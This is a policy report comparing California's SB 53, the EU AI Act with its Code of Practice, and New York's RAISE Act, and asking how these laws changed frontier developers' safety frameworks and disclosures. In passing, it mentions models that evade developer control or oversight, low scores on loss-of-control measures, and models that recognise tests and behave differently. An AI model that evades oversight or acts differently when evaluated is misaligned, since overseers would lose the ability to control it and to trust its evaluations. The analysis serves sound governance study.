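# Effects of enacted frontier AI laws on developer safety practices, 2025–2026

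## What the laws require, of whom and from when

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until the summer of 2025, these companies' safety commitments were almost entirely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but its duties do not start until 1 January 2027.

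It is not obvious how frontier AI laws affect the companies they cover. They might lead the least careful developers to adopt practices that more careful ones already had. They might lead developers to stop improving their practices or retreat to the legal minimum. Or they might mainly affect disclosure, changing what developers write and file but not their testing, security or release decisions. This section starts with the wording of the statutes because a company can obey a duty to describe its testing without running any new tests.

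Both state laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the signed text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 53*. Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But the measure is rough, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a new model below the threshold may outperform an older one above it.

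A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework". A framework typically names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits the developer to specified safeguards if a model reaches that threshold. For example, if tests indicate that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the framework may require filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would have to copy to run the model.

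A model safety report covers one model, usually at the time of its release. It describes what the developer tested for, what it found, and which safeguards it applied. Developers were already publishing such documents as system cards or model cards. SB 53 calls them transparency reports, but a developer may put the required information in a system card instead of publishing a separate document. The EU's counterpart, the Model Report, goes to the regulator.

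SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Many harms that people associate with chatbots, such as a single user's suicide, therefore fall outside the statute.

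### California: developers write the rules and must keep them

California enacted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, adopt safety and cybersecurity protocols before training began, undergo independent audits every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When he vetoed the bill, Newsom called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The legislature wrote SB 53 to try to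 carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from its own internal use of its models, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed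 version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

The statute requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company that sets its danger thresholds very high, or makes little use of outside assessors, can comply fully so long as its framework is candid about it. The company is, however, legally bound to follow its framework. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its published framework is liable to a civil penalty for that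 failure alone.

The usual shorthand for this bargain is "trust but verify". The state trusts each developer to decide what safe development involves, and then arranges for others to check whether the developer does what it wrote. For the checking SB 53 relies on several devices:

- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a term covering four categories of serious event, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).
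- Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents have protection against retaliation if they report dangers or violations.
- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and for large developers the ban extends to statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

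SB 53 does not require independent audits, the most direct form of verification. An earlier version required them from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same round of amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Verification therefore depends a good deal on outsiders who read the documents closely, employees willing to come forward, and an Attorney General with the staff to pursue a case.

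This design could plausibly weaken frameworks. The Attorney General can hold a company to a precise promise ("we will not release a model that passes test X without safeguard Y"), while a vague promise carries much less legal risk, so a cautious company lawyer would recommend the vague one. The opposing argument is that publication exposes vagueness, since journalists, customers and rival laboratories can compare companies' frameworks. The legislature plainly hoped that disclosure would raise the minimum standard in this way. In its findings in SB 53, it acknowledged that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

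Frontier developers below the revenue threshold face much lighter requirements. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a basic report with the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company, none of which concerns danger. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too. But the act's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it is unclear from the text how the state would enforce those duties against a smaller one.

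### The European Union: duties in the Act, details in the Code

The AI Act sets two tiers of requirements. The lower tier applies to providers of any general-purpose AI model. A provider is a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations, for models that can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

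The upper tier concerns catastrophic risk and consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable models. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* is broader than California's. It covers significant effects on the Union market that come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. When it does so, the provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides.

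The EU requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Providers that release these models as open source are not exempt. The EU's direct requirement to test differs considerably from California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe its approach to testing and then follow it.

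The EU AI Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what a sound risk assessment looks like. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to supply that detail. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for a provider to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same underlying duties and, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing the Code gives a provider less protection than complying with a harmonised European standard would, because only compliance with such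 a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider conforms to the Act.

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of all general-purpose models. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it prescribes what a safety framework must contain. A signatory must define risk tiers by measurable model capabilities, justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, set out the safeguards for each tier, estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and state who in the company is responsible. It must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory applies the framework to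 that model in a Model Report and sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

The Code specifies the contents of a framework in some detail, but as in California, signatories still set their own risk tiers and argue for their own criteria of acceptable risk. They must have both, and a regulator reads their reasoning. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, whereas signatories to the Code send the full framework and Model Report to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A reader without access to the AI Office's files could therefore easily underestimate the effect of the EU rules.

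The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for an older model does not indicate a breach before then. For the first year, the Commission could not impose fines, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

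Enforcement became possible on 2 August 2026. From that day, the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July has caused some confusion because it postponed the parts of the AI Act that concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It rolled back nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted during negotiations on the proposal that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

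### New York: a law that has not yet begun

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the original text with language close to California's. They adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Descriptions of the Act from 2025 are therefore mostly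 out of date.

The final RAISE Act still differs from California's SB 53 in some ways. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten framework topics, where California's statute has only "describes" and "approaches". A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their major owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and may write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. Cal OES has no general power to do this under SB 53. However,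 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final act has no third-party audits or whistleblower protection.

The New York State Senate's official code page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Nobody could breach or enforce the amended act in 2025 or 2026, so any effect it had in those years can only be anticipatory. A developer may, for example, have drafted its framework with New York's wording in mind or built an incident process fast enough for a 72-hour deadline. Because the act's framework duties so closely match those already in force under California's SB 53, it will also be hard to tell preparation for New York from compliance with SB 53.

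### The duties side by side

The comparison below covers the duties of the largest developers. It draws on the statutory text in GovBuddy, the amended act from the New York State Senate, and the European Commission's guidance and *Article 101*, which contains the EU penalty clause.

| Duty | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk | New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
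| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly; ten topics, no set standards | The Act requires risk assessment and mitigation; Code signatories write a framework with prescribed contents | As in California, but "in detail" |
| Model safety report | Publish at or before release, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Technical documentation for the AI Office on request; Code signatories also send a Model Report | As in California |
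| Incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the AI Office without undue delay | To the new state office within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
| Internal-use summary | To Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | No separate summary | To the new state office every three months, or on a schedule that the office agrees to |
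| Whistleblower protection | For staff responsible for critical-incident risks; an anonymous internal channel | No rule specific to model providers; the EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

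On internal use, the EU requires no quarterly summary, but its rules cover some models that a company never sells. The Commission considers a model to be placed on the market even when its provider uses it only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

### Who falls under which law

The EU threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American one, so a developer can easily fall under the first and not the second. Take an imaginary company in San Francisco that trains a language model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

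6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The company offers the model to customers in California, New York and Germany. Because the model's training compute is above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. The company has no obligations under California's SB 53, even though it has its offices and built the model there, because the training compute is below 10^26 operations. Its revenue makes no difference, because that law's revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

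If the company then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. If the company and its affiliates earned $300 million the year before, California requires the basic report and incident reports but no safety framework. If they earned $600 million, the full set of duties applies. SB 53 would have applied earlier, since its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power. A company can also fall under SB 53 but outside the AI Act if it offers a model well above 10^26 only in the United States and no use of the model touches the EU market.

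Different rules apply to companies that build on somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. SB 53 instead adds the computing power used for the developer's own modifications to that used for the preceding model.

These thresholds will probably change. The EU's is more exposed to technical progress. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. A Commission page that spring described the threshold as under review. California's Department of Technology has the task of recommending new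 definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The maximum penalties differ more than the thresholds do. The EU limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million if the Commission found that it had infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and could recover at most $1 million per violation from the same company. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit can also damage a developer's reputation. Still, if SB 53 has changed how the largest developers behave, fear of the fine is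 unlikely to be the main reason.

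## What developers did before the laws, and how to recognise a legal effect

Most leading developers had already had safety frameworks for nearly a year or longer when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The existence of a framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. A better test is to compare a company's conduct with what it would have done without the law, which requires a baseline.

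### Voluntary promises, 2023–2025

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they didn't disclose, since they had not promised to publish the details. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done for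 each commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything because of it. Without such reports, an outsider cannot tell whether a company adopted a practice because of a commitment or already had it.

The most important promise for the later laws came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The commitments drew on the three frameworks that already existed, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would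 be intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. A company that could not keep a model below the thresholds was not to develop or deploy it. Companies also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, with reasons, a voluntary predecessor to SB 53's duty to justify a material change to a framework.

Most signatories kept the promise to publish. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, examined nine further policies in March 2025, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) puts the total at twelve of the twenty signatories by May. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their commitment. That is slightly harsh on IBM and Samsung, which METR notes had published similar documents.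 The remaining six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing similar.

The prospect of legislation may have influenced even voluntary measures. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, a year before its duties for general-purpose models began, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year. A company drafting its framework that winter could easily see binding rules coming. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the Seoul commitments helped lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The baseline may therefore already reflect some anticipation of the laws, so a comparison that starts in mid-2025 could understate their effect.

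California's legislature knew that it was regulating an existing practice. In the act's findings, it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to remedy uneven reporting (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also said that the act is meant to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". On the legislature's own account, then, the direct effect of SB 53 would be on disclosure.

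### How closely existing practice matched the new rules

The EU's Code of Practice is more detailed than SB 53, so one might expect it to have required more new practices. Shortly before the EU duties began, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, checked how much precedent the Code had. They divided the sixteen safety and security commitments in its third draft into individual measures, then searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure.

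The paper found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft Code. Much of the draft was therefore familiar to the industry, though not to every company. It states that the mapping does not indicate legal compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it, and a company may not do what the passage describes. The comparison also used a draft rather than the final Code.

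*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a second study with the same lead author, measured how strong the commitments were. It scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm language ("we will") scored higher than discretionary language ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally towards the total.

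| Area | Median of twelve companies | Highest company | Best score on every criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. A hypothetical company that copied the strongest commitment found for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last column of the table). In governance, the median is 55 percentage points below this hypothetical company's score, probably because companies can borrow board risk committees and internal audits from older industries but mostly have not. In risk analysis, the hypothetical company would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest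 that the methods may not exist yet, in which case a law could not get companies to adopt them just by making the weakest companies copy the strongest.

Nearly all twelve companies shared some gaps. None committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's control, was 6%.

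These scores are more useful as a baseline than as grades. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so low marks are unsurprising. The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but behind it in two other assessments. SaferAI, where the authors worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Most importantly, the scores cover only what developers promised to do. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

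### Three possible effects and what each predicts

**Raising the floor** means that the least careful developers catch up with the more careful ones. The gap between the median of 18% and the ceiling of 54% leaves plenty of room for this. A law could have this effect because, unlike the Seoul commitments, it also binds companies that would prefer not to take part. But a developer can satisfy SB 53's duty to publish with a weak framework.

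**Freezing practice** means that developers stop improving or retreat to the legal minimum. The legal risk in making precise promises could encourage this, and so could the modesty of the laws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Such laws give leading developers no legal reason to go further. But these developers may have other reasons, such as customers who want assurance or models that are becoming more dangerous.

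**Shaping disclosure** means that a law changes companies' paperwork without changing their conduct. We would expect this from a statute that mostly requires companies to disclose information. It could still be useful if regulators or the public later use the documents to press for better conduct.

More than one of these could be true. A law might bring one company up to a minimum standard while freezing practice at another. It might also change conduct under one duty but only paperwork under another. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the second International AI Safety Report that it was too early to assess the effects of the new requirements in detail. More evidence has accumulated since, and four tests help to interpret it.

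| Test | If the laws raised the floor | If they froze practice | If they shaped disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing against legal dates | Developers that lacked a practice adopt it around the date a duty begins | Improvement slows or reverses once the duty is certain | Documents cluster around the dates; testing and releases do not change with them |
| Statutory wording in company documents | Legal terms arrive with commitments that are new to the company | Legal terms replace stricter or more precise commitments | Legal terms arrive, but the practice they describe is the same |
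| Laggards compared with leaders | Laggards catch up | Leaders stall or fall back | Documents become more alike; conduct does not |
| Signatories of the Code compared with non-signatories | Signatories that were behind gain more on the Code's measures | Signatories stop at the Code's requirements while others keep improving | Signatories produce more documents but test and secure their models much as others do |

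#### Timing

The most important dates are 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began; 29 September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53; 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect; and 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It is easier to rule out a legal cause from timing than to establish one. For example, SB 53 cannot have caused the twelve frameworks that existed by May 2025, unless developers adopted them in anticipation of the law.

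Developers were also weakening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework of August 2025 used "may" in several places where the February version had used "would". Google DeepMind's third framework removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its danger thresholds. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. In revisions completed before 1 January 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% in later revisions. The samples are small and language models did much of the coding, so the difference means little. Weakening was already the usual direction of change before the law took effect, so a company that weakened its framework in 2026 is not, for that reason alone,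 an example of the law freezing practice.

The timing of xAI's August revision is also not enough on its own to separate the influence of the EU duties from that of SB 53, because the revision appeared in the month the EU duties began, while SB 53 was still a bill.

#### Statutory wording

Copied wording is stronger evidence because it shows which law the text came from. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, and Zhu found that this clause follows the statute almost word for word. The clause is hard to explain without the law. But it governs how Anthropic reports changes, so it is evidence about disclosure, not about how the company tests or secures its models.

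Shared wording is weaker evidence of a legal effect when the phrase is older than the law. xAI's 2025 framework set a threshold at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain attacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar form and the same $1 billion figure. The company may have followed a bill, legislators may have followed industry, or both may have used an earlier source. The absence of legal language in a company's documents is also weak evidence that a law had no effect, since the company can change its tests without changing its wording.

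#### Laggards and leaders

If the laws raised the floor, the developers furthest behind should improve most. That would shrink the gap between developers, but so would a decline among the leaders. In the scores above, Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% are 26 points apart, and the gap would halve if either company moved to 21%. A rise by Cohere would fit a rising floor, while a fall by Anthropic would fit frozen practice, so each company needs to be followed separately.

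Low-scoring developers also differ in how they revise their commitments. Meta and xAI both scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. By Zhu's count, Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11. xAI's June 2026 revision added 10, strengthened another 10, and weakened, removed or relocated 24.

Lagging developers may also catch up for reasons unrelated to law. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, attributes some of the improvement at AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM to such public scoring. If low-scoring developers outside a law's scope improve as fast as those inside it, the law is probably not the main cause of the improvement.

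#### Signatories and non-signatories

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in full, and Meta did not. Simply comparing the two groups after the Code began would be misleading, because companies chose whether to sign. Those that already did most of what the Code requires had to change the least if they signed, so signatories would probably have better safety practices than non-signatories even if the Code had no effect.

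A fairer method compares how much each group changed. Suppose that signatories carried out 12 of 20 measures on average before the Code and 16 after it, while non-signatories went from 6 to 9. Signatories end up 7 measures ahead, but they were 6 ahead to begin with. The additional gain is:

(16 − 12) − (9 − 6) = 1 measure.

Even that one measure shows the effect of signing only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful with so few companies. A result of zero would not rule out a legal effect, because non-signatories have the same duties under the AI Act, and the Act might have led both groups to improve. This test measures what the Code adds to the Act, but is of little use for measuring the effect of the Act itself.

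### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing developers' safeguards before and after a law does not isolate the law's effect, because models became more capable in the same months and safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability. A company that never changes its framework will therefore add safeguards as its models improve.

An imaginary developer adopted a framework in 2024. It tests how much each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model scores 50 or more, the developer adds filters and tighter security. A disclosure law takes effect on 1 January 2026. The table also shows what would happen if the developer responded to the law by raising its threshold to 65, so that it had fewer commitments it could break.

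| Model release | Test score | Safeguards if the threshold stays at 50 | Safeguards if it rises to 65 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 30 | No | No |
| September 2025 | 45 | No | No |
| February 2026 | 58 | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | 70 | Yes | Yes |

With the threshold at 50 throughout, neither model released before the law has the extra safeguards and both later models do. A reader comparing the two periods would credit the law with a large improvement, although the developer followed the same rule all along. With the higher threshold, the number of models with the safeguards still rises, from none of two to one of two. The reader would again think the law had helped, even though the developer had become less careful and released the February model without safeguards that the old rule would have required.

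Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because tests had triggered early warnings or could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. The developers were acting on conditional promises in their own frameworks. Someone who compared the safeguards on models from early 2025 and early 2026, knowing only the dates of the laws, could easily mistake those decisions for legal compliance. Changes in disclosure can mislead in the same way, because a developer has more to report about a more dangerous model and may publish a longer system card even without a law. Federal intervention and commercial pressure could also have changed developers' behaviour in the same period.

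Researchers can correct for this by holding capability constant. In the example, they would ask whether a model that scored 58 would have received safeguards in 2025 and whether it did in 2026. With real test scores this comparison is only rough, because developers need new tests when models approach the top score, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Comparing the written thresholds in successive frameworks avoids both problems, but it shows only what a company promised to do.

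## The duty to publish a safety framework

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but the developer chooses which document to use. It can use its existing voluntary framework, which makes the promises in that framework enforceable, or it can write a new document, in which case the law doesn't cover the voluntary one. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers when Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks in 2025, both wrote new documents.

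### What a framework must contain

Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in light of the test results;
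4. reviewing the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes;
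10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Code of Practice covers most of the same topics but requires more reasoning. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, describes the differences in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). For each risk, a signatory must describe the steps by which a model could lead to harm, then estimate the harm's probability and severity in numbers or words. It must set its risk tiers in advance, so that it cannot wait until just before a release to decide what counts as dangerous. It must also name the kinds of attacker its security should withstand and have qualified outsiders evaluate its models, though the Code allows some exceptions.

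Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a novice make a known pathogen. Under SB 53, it could write that it tests models with expert help and treats "significant assistance" as dangerous. Under the Code, it would need to choose and defend a measurable tier, such as a model that lets novices complete 50% of the steps in a laboratory protocol. It would also describe how such help could lead to an attack, estimate the likelihood, and explain why the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. Finally, it would add a safety margin, perhaps by acting when novices complete 40% of the steps.

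According to Papadatos, no company's framework fully covered the Code's four compulsory risks in July 2025. Anthropic's did not treat cyber offence thoroughly and omitted manipulation, while Meta's omitted loss of control. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, similarly complained that companies were "cherry picking" their risks. Campos expected the Code to improve both the weakest and the strongest safety practices, and guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of its commitments by mid-2026. Campos also expected the risk estimates to reach governments but not the public, because no company wants to publish the probability that it will contribute to a mass killing.

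### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic could have designated its existing Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the oldest framework in the industry, but chose to publish a separate one. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explained that the FCF would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thought best practice should be.

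The FCF covers how Anthropic assesses and mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The most detailed public account of its contents is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies from a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. It describes the FCF as updated in March 2026, with two tiers for each of four risks:

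| Risk | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meaningful help with attacks | Fully autonomous cyber operations |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help with known kinds of weapon | Help with novel weapons |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Help with building the infrastructure for a campaign | Running campaigns with techniques that adapt autonomously |
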